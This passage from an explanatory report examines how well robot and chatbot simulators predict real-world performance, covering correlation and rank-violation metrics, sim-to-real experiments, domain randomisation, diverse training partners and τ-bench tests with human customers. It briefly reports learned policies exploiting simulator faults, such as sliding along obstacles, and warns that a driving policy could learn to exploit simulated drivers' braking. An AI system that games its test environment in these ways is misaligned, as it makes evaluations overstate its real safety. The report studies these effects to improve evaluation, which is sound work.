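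Much of the trouble came from collisions. When the simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stops on contact. Models had learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

Three of the nine models had trained with sliding switched on. Their combined scores, which run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.16 higher in the competition simulator than in reality, compared with 0.08 for the other six. This fits the theory that policies learn to exploit a simulator's faults during training, although three models are too few to prove it.

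Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation, trying sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the combined score, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 9 to 5. Real robots do move imprecisely, so the team suspected that its model of movement error was unrealistic.

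The team used the same nine models to choose these settings and to measure the improvement, so part of the improvement may be luck, much as in the simulation optimisation bias. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because sliding is a known fault with an obvious effect, but a test on new models would have given a fairer figure.

With the new settings, the simulator went from overstating performance to slightly understating it, and the correlations don't show either error. The nine models' combined scores averaged 0.57 in reality, 0.67 in the original simulator and 0.52 in the corrected one.

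### Correlation and rank violation

Plot each policy as a point, with its simulated score $x_i$ along one axis and its real score $y_i$ along the other. The Pearson correlation, which Kadian and colleagues used, measures how close the points come to a rising straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages.

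Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of the Pearson correlation. It is lower when the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved, even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly. It can also vary widely when the policies have similar real scores, because most of the differences between them are then noise.

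Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' positions (1st, 2nd, 3rd and so on) instead of their scores. That solves the problem of curves, but it ignores how far apart two misplaced policies are in reality. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, the violation for a pair is the real difference between them when the simulator gets their order wrong, and zero otherwise:

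$$V_{ij}=\begin{cases}|R_i-R_j| & \text{if the simulated order of } i \text{ and } j \text{ is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For each policy, take the worst violation it is involved in, then average over the $N$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}$$

Lower is better. Here is an invented example with four policies and two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
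|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking, so the rank correlations are equal. Simulator X swaps B and C, which are 5 points apart in reality, and its rank violation is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.025. Simulator Y swaps C and D, which are 35 points apart, and its violation is seven times larger. Someone who relied on Y to choose between C and D would pick the much worse one.

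Rank violation penalizes a simulator too lightly when every policy fails in it, because a simulated tie counts only against the worse policy of the pair. If all four policies scored zero in simulation, the rank violation would be 0.26, about half the 0.49 for a completely reversed order. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from tests of policies that thread a rope through a clip. In IsaacLab, a standard simulator, success rates were consistently low, which kept the rank violation down to 0.270 even though the Pearson correlation was only 0.237. The paper's own simulator, which fits the rope's stiffness to video of a real rope, had a rank violation of 0.174 and a correlation of 0.901.

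### Perfect agreement at the wrong level

Neither correlation nor rank violation measures whether the simulated scores are too high or too low. Suppose three chatbots fail in 4, 8 and 12 percent of real conversations, and in 1, 2 and 3 percent of simulated ones. The points lie on a straight line, so the Pearson correlation is 1. Every pair is in the right order, so the rank violation is 0. Yet each chatbot fails four times as often with people as in the test. A company that releases any chatbot with a simulated failure rate below 5 percent would release all three, although only one has a real failure rate below 5 percent.

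This happens because multiplying all the simulated scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves both measures unchanged. To detect the problem, researchers need a measure of how far the simulated scores are from the real ones, such as the signed gap (here 3, 6 and 9 percentage points) or the calibration error used with simulated users.

Li and colleagues built their simulator to compare policies, and they write that they aim for relative performance, not an exact copy of real behaviour. However, a safety limit applies to the absolute failure rate.

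### SIMPLER in 2024 and in 2026

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the real test set-ups of two robot arms. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until commands recorded from the real arm moved it along the path the real arm had taken. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. The policies tested in SIMPLER had learned from recordings of real robots, so they could not have learned the simulator's faults in training, as Kadian and colleagues' models could.

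The results in 2024 were strong. For six policies on three kinds of task with one of the arms, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the average rank violation was 0.056. But one of the six policies came from the beginning of its training, and this wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to reach. On the task of picking up a drinks can, for instance, the correlation was 0.976, but it would have been about 0.62 without the two policies that succeeded less than 30 percent of the time in reality.

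Simulator error doesn't fully explain that lower figure. The three best policies succeeded in 85, 91 and 92 percent of 75 real trials each, and those rates are too close to establish the policies' true order. The experiment shows that SIMPLER could distinguish good policies from bad ones, but it gives less evidence about whether SIMPLER could rank the good ones.

A larger comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026), tested five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as moving objects and opening containers, on a real robot arm and in three simulators. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the layout of the objects, and the wording of the instruction, and they also swapped in objects new to the policy.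 The study included 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

The table gives the rank correlation between simulation and reality for each kind of change, and the average rank violation. SIMPLER had no test with new objects.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average rank correlation | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.128 |
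| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.402, less than half the 2024 figure. SIMPLER lacked one of the tests, but that doesn't explain why it ranked last, because REALM still averages 0.70 and VLA-Arena 0.60 on the three kinds of change that all the simulators cover. However, much else had changed since 2024, including the robot, the tasks and the policies, and the new study compared five finished policies, without a barely trained one to widen the range of performance.

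The cameras may also have lowered SIMPLER's correlation. SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only for a fixed camera. The 2026 study used a robot set-up called DROID, which usually includes a wrist camera whose view changes as the arm moves. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) found in simulated tests that one of the five policies, π0.5, depends heavily on the wrist camera. Its success rate fell to 2 percent when they covered that camera and to 20 percent when they covered the other one. Nobody has tested how much of SIMPLER's lower correlation comes from the cameras, the policies or the tasks.

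### How noisy a ranking of five policies is

With only five policies, a rank correlation is very uncertain. A simulator that ranked the policies at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time, and 0.4 or more about 26 percent of the time. Swapping two neighbours in the simulated order can change the correlation by 0.1 to 0.4. Averaging over four kinds of change reduces this uncertainty, but less than four independent experiments would, because the same five policies are tested under each kind of change.

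The real ranking is noisy too. The researchers made five real runs for each policy, task and kind of change, so each real success rate comes from about 45 runs. If two policies truly succeed 55 and 45 percent of the time, and the runs are independent, about one comparison in six will rank them in the wrong order. In those cases, even a perfect simulator would disagree with the real results. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators. They also rebuilt REALM's layout test to move the objects that the robot handles, so its score of 0.90 on that test doesn't apply to the original version.

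*RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that generates video of what the robot would see next. The paper compares the results of eight policies in the simulator with their results on a real-world leaderboard. The correlation rose as the number and variety of trials grew. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, gives the correlation as 0.989.

Picking the single best policy can be easier than ordering all of them. In the June 2026 study, REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, and it was the best policy in the real tests under three of them. Always choosing π0.5 without using a simulator would have been right just as often.

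### Failing in the same ways

A developer also wants to know what makes a policy fail. The June 2026 researchers measured this by comparing each policy's success rate $S_d$ under one kind of change with its highest and lowest success rates across all of them:

$$I_d=\frac{S_{\max}-S_d}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

The result is 0 for the change that does the least damage and 1 for the one that does the most. Averaged over the five policies, the figures were:

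| | Vision | Wording | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | – |

On the real robot, new objects reduced every policy's performance the most, and REALM reproduced this. In VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced performance the most and new objects had fairly little effect, so a developer relying on it might spend months on layout and neglect the greater weakness. The simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced the pattern of failures better, and the researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in reality. Three simulators are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern of failures is worth checking whether or not it predicts how well a simulator ranks policies.

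The same check would be useful for a chatbot test. Simulated users might rank chatbots correctly overall but wrongly make slang look more dangerous than hidden suicidal intent, and the developer would then fix the wrong problem. Like correlation, though, this measure ignores the overall failure rate, so a simulator could reproduce the pattern exactly and still show only a tenth of the real failures.

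Li and colleagues had already used SIMPLER to predict a failure that nobody had tested for on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and the policy RT-1-X was less so. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29 percent to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76 to 52 percent. This is stronger evidence for SIMPLER than a correlation with results the team already had, because the team ran the simulation before the real test, which could have contradicted it.

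### Simulators that are too pessimistic or too optimistic

A simulator can also make policies look worse than they are. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) turn a short video of a robot's workspace into a simulated copy, mainly to produce training data. To check the copy, they ran three policies in it and on the real robot. The two tasks were putting a block into a bowl and putting a banana and then a peach onto a plate. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with a rank violation of zero and Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

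Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the two rates were equal and low. Each policy had 15 trials per task, so one trial changes the success rate by 6.7 points. Each gap is therefore only one or two trials and could easily be chance, though chance is less likely to explain why all five are in the same direction. A safety test with the same error would have made the system look less safe than it was.

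SIMPLER underestimated success on one task and overestimated it on another. On the can task, five of the six policies scored 11 to 21 points lower in simulation than in reality, and the sixth scored about the same. On a task with the other robot arm, putting an aubergine into a basket, the simulator ranked three policies correctly, with a correlation of 0.99, but two of them scored higher in simulation than in reality. One succeeded 43 percent of the time in simulation and 23 percent in reality, and the other 57 percent in simulation and 43 percent in reality. The third failed every time in both. The same team had built both simulations using much the same methods, so an underestimate on one task did not mean that the next would also be an underestimate.

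The error can even differ between two policies on the same task. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compares two policies across nine combinations of scene and task. In eight, the policy that did better in reality also did better in simulation. In the ninth, which involved a cup, the first policy succeeded 40 percent of the time in reality and 37.5 percent in simulation, while the second succeeded 35 percent of the time in reality and 73.75 percent in simulation. A developer who trusted the simulator would choose the second policy and expect it to succeed more than twice as often as it really does.

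### How far a validation reaches

A paired experiment validates a simulator only for the policies, tasks and conditions it tested. Kim and colleagues compared their simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials from other laboratories, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. They had fewer real trials for opening and closing drawers and similar objects, and those correlations were positive but much less certain. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the wording of instructions changed, but no better than chance when the images changed. Similarly, a simulated user that gives realistic results for refund requests may be useless for testing how a chatbot handles a crisis.

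A simulator's validation can also fail to hold for new policies. SIMPLER's 2024 correlations came from policies that had never trained in it. Policies trained in SIMPLER might learn its faults, as Kadian and colleagues' models learned to slide, and the old correlations wouldn't reflect this. The same problem can arise when developers tune a chatbot against simulated users after those users were last compared with people.

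The robot experiments also provide very little evidence about rare failures, because the policies they test fail often. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in a thousand, a test of 1,115 conversations, the number of real runs in the June 2026 study, would contain about one failure.

Researchers may be able to run the fewest real trials where failure is most dangerous. When Li and colleagues tested a barely trained policy on opening and closing drawers, the operators stopped after two real trials because the policy might damage the robot. The team recorded its real success rate as zero. In simulation, where nothing could break, the policy succeeded 14 percent of the time. Researchers who want to compare simulated users with people in crisis have an even stronger reason to stop early, because a chatbot's failure could harm someone.

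## Robot experiments that narrow the gap

Roboticists have four main ways to narrow the performance gap. They can measure the real robot and set the simulator to match, vary the simulator's settings during training, train a second model to correct the simulator's errors, or train the policy partly on real data. Measurement and learned corrections change the simulator, so they can also make its test scores more accurate. Varying the settings and training on real data may make the policy work better in reality, but they don't correct the simulator.

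### Setting the simulator to match the robot

Engineers call the measuring approach system identification. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a paper on controlling a robot arm and hand, the researchers command each joint to follow a set of smooth waves and record how it moves. They then send the same commands to the simulated joint and search for the stiffness and damping that bring its movement closest to the recording.

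Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested how much measuring is worth doing. They trained policies in simulation to control a pendulum, and used a second simulator with hidden settings in place of a real pendulum. The second simulator's pendulum had a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5, while the training simulator initially set both to 1. In each measuring run, they applied random torques and recorded the pendulum's speed with added noise. They then tried 3,721 combinations of mass and length and kept the one that best predicted the recorded speeds.

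The table shows how the trained policies scored on the hidden pendulum. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Measuring runs | Settings used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed values | −771 |
| 0 | Random values from the full plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | Measured values | about −420 |
| 10 | Measured values | −344 |
| 50 | Measured values | −337 |

The first ten runs brought most of the improvement, and the next forty added little. The estimates stayed fairly inaccurate, with their average distance from the true settings falling only from 1.12 to 0.64 after 50 runs. The policy therefore improved a great deal even though the simulator was still clearly wrong.

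This was an easy case because both pendulums obeyed the same equations and some choice of mass and length would have made them identical. Real robots have loose gears, delays and contact forces that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Rizvi and Tomar therefore limit their advice to properties that the simulator can represent and the engineer can measure.

### Varying the simulator's settings

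Domain randomisation became popular for robot vision after Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used only simulated pictures to train neural networks to locate simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. For each picture, the researchers randomly changed the colours and patterns of every surface, the lighting, the camera's position and the number of other objects on the table, from none to ten. They did not try to make the patterns realistic. They hypothesised that, with enough variation, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

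On 480 real photographs, the networks' average error was about 1.5 centimetres. A robot that used two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, including on cluttered tables. However, the error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so tests in simulation overstated the networks' accuracy by a factor of three to five.

The method failed when reality fell outside the randomised range. Tobin and colleagues trained some networks on pictures that showed only the target object. On cluttered real tables, these networks had an average error of 7.2 centimetres, against 1.8 for networks trained with clutter. When the target stood alone, the errors were similar, at 1.5 and 1.3 centimetres. But the clutter in training didn't have to match the real clutter exactly. A network trained to find a tin of Spam among geometric shapes guided the robot to it among unfamiliar food items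 in 9 of 10 attempts.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes methods that automatically widen or narrow the range of each randomised simulator setting according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range, but an engineer still has to choose which settings to vary, such as clutter. *HyperSim* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, notes that choosing the ranges often takes expertise and tedious trial and error. Chen and colleagues explain that engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the randomised simulations vary around real conditions.

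A range can also be too wide. The full range in the pendulum experiment included the true mass and length, yet training on it gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of training on the wrong assumed values. After measurement, training on the widest band around the measured values lowered the score by another 165 to 198 points. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, though they add that a harder task may have needed longer training. Randomisation without measurement helped when they set the hidden pendulum's true values much further from the assumed ones.

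Memory, one of the conditions in Chen and colleagues' theory, may have been what was missing. The training algorithm Rizvi and Tomar used normally produces policies without memory, which can't use their earlier movements to identify which pendulum they are controlling.

An experiment on a real robot shows what such information can add. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, had a robot push a T-shaped block whose balance they changed by moving a small metal weight. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded 79 percent of the time with the weight at the bottom of the T, and 23 percent with it at the top. The researchers then trained a policy that takes the block's centre of mass as an input, and estimated that centre in two ways while the robot worked. GPT-5 guessed it from photographs, and ten small models inferred it from the robot's recent actions and what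 it had observed. The system combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\theta_1/\sigma_1^2+\theta_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the estimates and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their uncertainties. If the estimate from the photographs is 2 centimetres with an uncertainty of 1, and the estimate from the pushing is 5 with an uncertainty of 2, the combined estimate is 2.6. With this method, the success rate rose to 100 percent for the bottom weight and 57 percent for the top weight. Wang and colleagues found that the system needed both the photographs and the pushing.

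### Learning the simulator's errors

When a simulator's physics is wrong in kind, as when it treats a soft arm as rigid, better settings may not help. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an alternative in which a learned model corrects the simulator. Engineers record real movements, compare them with the simulator's predictions, and train the model on the differences. The model can correct the simulator's output, or it can change the action that goes in:

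$$s_{t+1}=T_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+\delta(s_t,a_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{t+1}=T_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the learned correction. Researchers have used such corrections for the air forces on fast drones and for a soft arm driven by air pressure.

*ASAP* (2025) corrects the actions of a humanoid robot that imitates recorded movements. The researchers first train a policy in simulation with basic domain randomisation. This policy follows the movements poorly on the real robot, so they record its runs there, train the correction on those recordings, and continue training the policy in the corrected simulator.

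Suppose a real knee motor delivers only 80 percent of the torque the policy commands. When the policy commands 10 units in simulation, the correction subtracts 2, so the simulated knee is as weak as the real one. The policy then learns to command 12.5 units to produce 10.

The correction is trained on recordings of situations that the old policy reached. A new policy may reach other situations, where the correction is a guess. Engineers can record the new policy and retrain the correction. To do the same for a simulated user, a developer would need new conversations between people and the chatbot each time the chatbot changed.

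### Training on real data

Engineers can also train the policy directly on real data by mixing recordings of real robots with simulated ones, a method called co-training. *HyperSim* argues that a policy trained on both must learn to rely on features that simulation and reality share. *Physical AI* reports a co-training experiment on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, in which average success rose from 45 to 83 percent. Because the method combined real demonstrations with two kinds of simulated data, the figure doesn't show how much the real data would have achieved alone.

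In fine-tuning, the policy trains first in simulation and then on the real robot. Randomisation can shorten the second stage. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites an experiment with a robotic marble maze in which policies trained with randomisation needed fewer fine-tuning steps.

Both methods need real data from the situations that matter. A robot learning to stack blocks can gather that data safely, even if it drops a few hundred of them. Letting a chatbot practise on people in crisis could harm them, so its developer has to learn from past conversations.

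### Adapting policies to the simulator

Policies can also be fine-tuned on simulated rather than real data, to adapt them to a simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the June 2026 comparison of three robot simulators, tested whether to do this before evaluating policies in the simulator. The researchers collected a few demonstrations per task in REALM, their best simulator, and briefly fine-tuned the policies on them without changing REALM itself.

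After fine-tuning, the average rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the average rank violation fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The pattern of failures also matched better, as the average error in how much each kind of change hurts a policy fell from 0.110 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some policies did worse on some tasks, including stacking a cube, so the better agreement didn't come from higher scores across all policies and tasks.

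According to the researchers, a policy can fail in a simulator simply because the images and controls are unfamiliar. Such failures are poor evidence of how the policy would do in reality, and a little practice removes them.

Too much fine-tuning on the simulated tasks made the test less accurate. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement between simulated and real results. With twenty, the ranking of the policies was still reasonable, but the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had learned the simulated tasks so closely that changes such as new wording stopped affecting them, which hid weaknesses that would appear on the real robot. They compared only three amounts of fine-tuning, with five policies, so ten is not a general rule.

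Chatbots have less to gain from this kind of practice because they receive text from both simulated users and real people, whereas a robot policy trained on real camera images has to adapt to a simulator's graphics. Chatbots can still practice too much, as the agents in *LOGIGEN* did when they overfitted to one simulated user.

### Learning to cook with a copy of oneself

None of these experiments involves a person who reacts to what the robot does. The closest parallel comes from game-playing agents that train with simulated partners and then work with people. To study such agents, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Both earn the same reward for each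 soup, so they do best by dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

Agents trained against copies of themselves had already beaten experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues explain why that success might not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent gains when the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, it expects a reward of 3 and receives 7. But an agent that relies on a perfect partner in a cooperative game can lose badly. In their example of this, the agent expects 8, but both players receive 1 because the person makes a different choice.

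The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves or with other agents learning at the same time. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, used half of them to build a model that imitated people, and trained another agent with this model. They used the other half to build a second model, which served as a simulated human for testing. Agents trained only with other agents did very well with their usual partners and much worse with the simulated human.

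The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with imitations of people scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in the remaining two. Much of the trouble came from habits that suited the agents' training partners. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agent used only the top pot and would wait for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

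Testing the self-trained agents with copies of themselves would have greatly overstated their performance. The imitation model was a better test partner, but the differences between agents were larger with it than with people. The researchers suspect this is because people learned to work around inflexible agents. For instance, one agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move. The imitation model couldn't learn during a game, so it probably made the self-trained agents look worse than they were with people.

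### Training with many partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested training an agent with many different human models, none of which needs to be accurate on its own if together they cover the range of human behaviour. They called this "a variant of domain randomization".

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cooperate with people without modelling them. They first trained 32 agents to play the game Overcooked, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent, then trained a final agent to cooperate with all 96.

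In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with any rival agent, and people preferred it as a partner. One rival had trained with a model that imitated human players, so in this experiment training with diverse artificial partners worked better than training with a human model. That model was built from only half of a small set of recordings, five games per kitchen, and a better model might have produced a stronger rival.

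The kind of diversity among training partners mattered a great deal. Strouse and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with different sets of partners and tested each version with simulated partners. The figures are average soups delivered per game.

| Test partner | Three skill levels | Fully trained partners only | Three skill levels and varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
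| Agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

When trained without the unskilled partners, the agent delivered fewer than half as many soups with the imitated human, probably because people in the study often stood still, as untrained agents often do but fully trained ones rarely do. Varying the partners' network designs did not improve the results further. The number of partners mattered less. With partners trained from four starting points, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the imitated human, compared with 10.6 for 32 starting points and 10.8 for 128.

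*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an attempt to create partners that divide the work in different ways. The researchers tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks collide unless they agree on a direction. Only the agent trained for diverse conventions scored higher with people than an expert human partner did.

### Simulated and human partners at home

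*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated and human partners in a setting closer to robotics. A simulated robot and a human figure had to move two objects to the right places in a simulated house. Software controlled the human figure in some tests, and a person controlled it with a mouse and keyboard in others. The house and the robot were simulated in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the partner.

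One robot trained with a single partner and succeeded 98.5 percent of the time with it. With ten test partners, about two-thirds of them new to the robot, its success rate fell to 50.9 percent. Another robot trained with three partners that the researchers had deliberately made different, so that they moved one object, the other, or both. It succeeded 71.8 percent of the time with the test partners. A third robot trained with eight partners that had started from different random points but ended up behaving alike, and it succeeded only 48.5 percent of the time.

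Puig and colleagues then tested the first two robots with 30 people, who played ten rounds with each, and every round succeeded. Both robots had done far worse with simulated partners, so the simulation erred in the opposite direction from a test that overstates safety. The researchers report that people reacted to the robot more than the simulated partners did, guessing its goal and changing their plans, or stepping aside to let it pass.

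The success rate with people also partly reflects their own ability, since they could finish the task alone and so make up for a poor robot. Speed is a better measure of what the robots contributed. Compared with working alone, people were 34 percent more efficient with the robot trained with one partner and 23 percent more efficient with the robot trained with three. Puig and colleagues found the same order with simulated partners and conclude that simulation can indicate which robot is better. That evidence is weak because the difference in completion time between the two robots was not statistically significant. With simulated partners, the robot trained with three partners had a clearly higher success rate, while people succeeded every time with both robots.

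A person's ability to compensate would be much less reassuring in a chatbot test. Someone asking for a refund may rephrase the request until the chatbot understands it, so a simulated customer who gives up early would make the chatbot look worse than it is. Someone in crisis may be less able to correct a chatbot that has misunderstood, so a test whose simulated user patiently explains the danger again will overstate the chatbot's safety.

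### How far partner diversity extends

Training with many partners has the same structure as domain randomisation, except that the partner is drawn at random instead of the world. The conditions for success are also fairly easy to meet in Overcooked. Each player has only six possible actions, so untrained and half-trained partners cover much of what a confused person might do. A blocked corridor delays the players by only a few seconds. The agents in Strouse and colleagues' experiment also had memory, so they could adjust to a partner during the game.

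Diverse training partners can still leave out important differences between people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignored the person's choice and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but all of them had learned to pursue the same reward. A set of simulated users can have the same fault if they differ in age, mood and writing style but all want the chatbot's help to succeed. Experiments with language models can test whether varied personas avoid this fault.

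Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners. The levelling-off at 32 comes from a game with simple actions and a known score, and there is no reason to expect that number to be enough for conversation. The partners were also frozen during the final agent's training, so they couldn't come to trust the agent, grow tired of it or learn to manipulate it over several weeks, as people can with a chatbot.

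Driving tests need simulated people too. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about human behaviour. If every simulated driver brakes when another car cuts in, a self-driving car could learn to cut in and have no collisions in the test. Adding drivers who brake late would expose the problem. But if only one simulated driver in a thousand fails to brake at all, a policy trained for the best average score might still cut in, unless the penalty for a crash outweighs the time saved in the other 999 cases.

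## Simulated and human customers given the same tasks

The chatbot studies closest to the paired robot experiments are in customer service. Researchers can write down a customer's request in advance, and a computer can check afterwards whether the chatbot carried it out. Two research teams replaced the simulated customers in one such test, τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), with people.

### How τ-bench works

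*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests chatbots in two imaginary businesses, a shop and an airline. The chatbot has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the business's database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the chatbot can't see. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The only correct outcome is for the chatbot to return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

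The conversation can take any course, because the automatic score depends only on how it ends:

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and the second is 1 if the chatbot's messages contain all the required information. Each factor is otherwise 0. Yao and colleagues point out that a chatbot can score 1 and still break the policy, for instance by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

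Replacing the simulated customer with a person and changing nothing else gives the same paired design as in robotics. The robot experiments usually compared several policies in one or a few simulators, whereas the τ-bench experiments with people compared many simulated customers using a single chatbot.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a task's instructions and played the customer it described in a chat with GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers.

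GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding 77.8 percent of the time with the easiest one. If failing a task counted as a safety failure, the signed gap for that simulator would be +14.2 percentage points, because GPT-5.2 failed 36.4 percent of the time with people and 22.2 percent with the simulator.

Since 77.8 percent is the highest of 31 results, luck probably raised it a little. But if all the simulators were equally easy, the highest result would be only about 4 points above their shared average. The team also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played their parts badly. Without this filtering, success might have been lower and the gap wider.

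To measure how closely the simulators resembled people, the researchers combined six scores into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives out information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. For each habit, such as using polite phrases, they compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

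A simulator that is polite in 49 percent of its messages, when people are polite in 15.3 percent, gets 48 out of 100 for politeness. The fifth score compares the ratings that simulated and human customers gave the chatbot. The sixth is based on calibration error, which measures the difference in success rates:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b w_b\left|s_b^{\text{sim}}-s_b^{\text{human}}\right|$$

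Here $b$ is a group of tasks of similar difficulty, $s_b$ is the success rate in that group, and $w_b$ is the group's weight. If success in simulation is 10 points too high on half the tasks and 10 points too low on the other half, the overall success rates match, but the calibration error is 10 points.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall similarity score of any simulator, at 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Even those groups had a calibration error of 8.1 points, probably mostly due to chance, since each supplied only one conversation per task. A simulator with a calibration error close to 8 points is therefore doing well.

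Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that figure exactly, although its similarity score was only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a calibration error of 11.9 points. A simulated customer can evidently reproduce a chatbot's success rate fairly well without behaving much like a person, and a more humanlike one won't necessarily match it better.

### Politeness, early information and pushback

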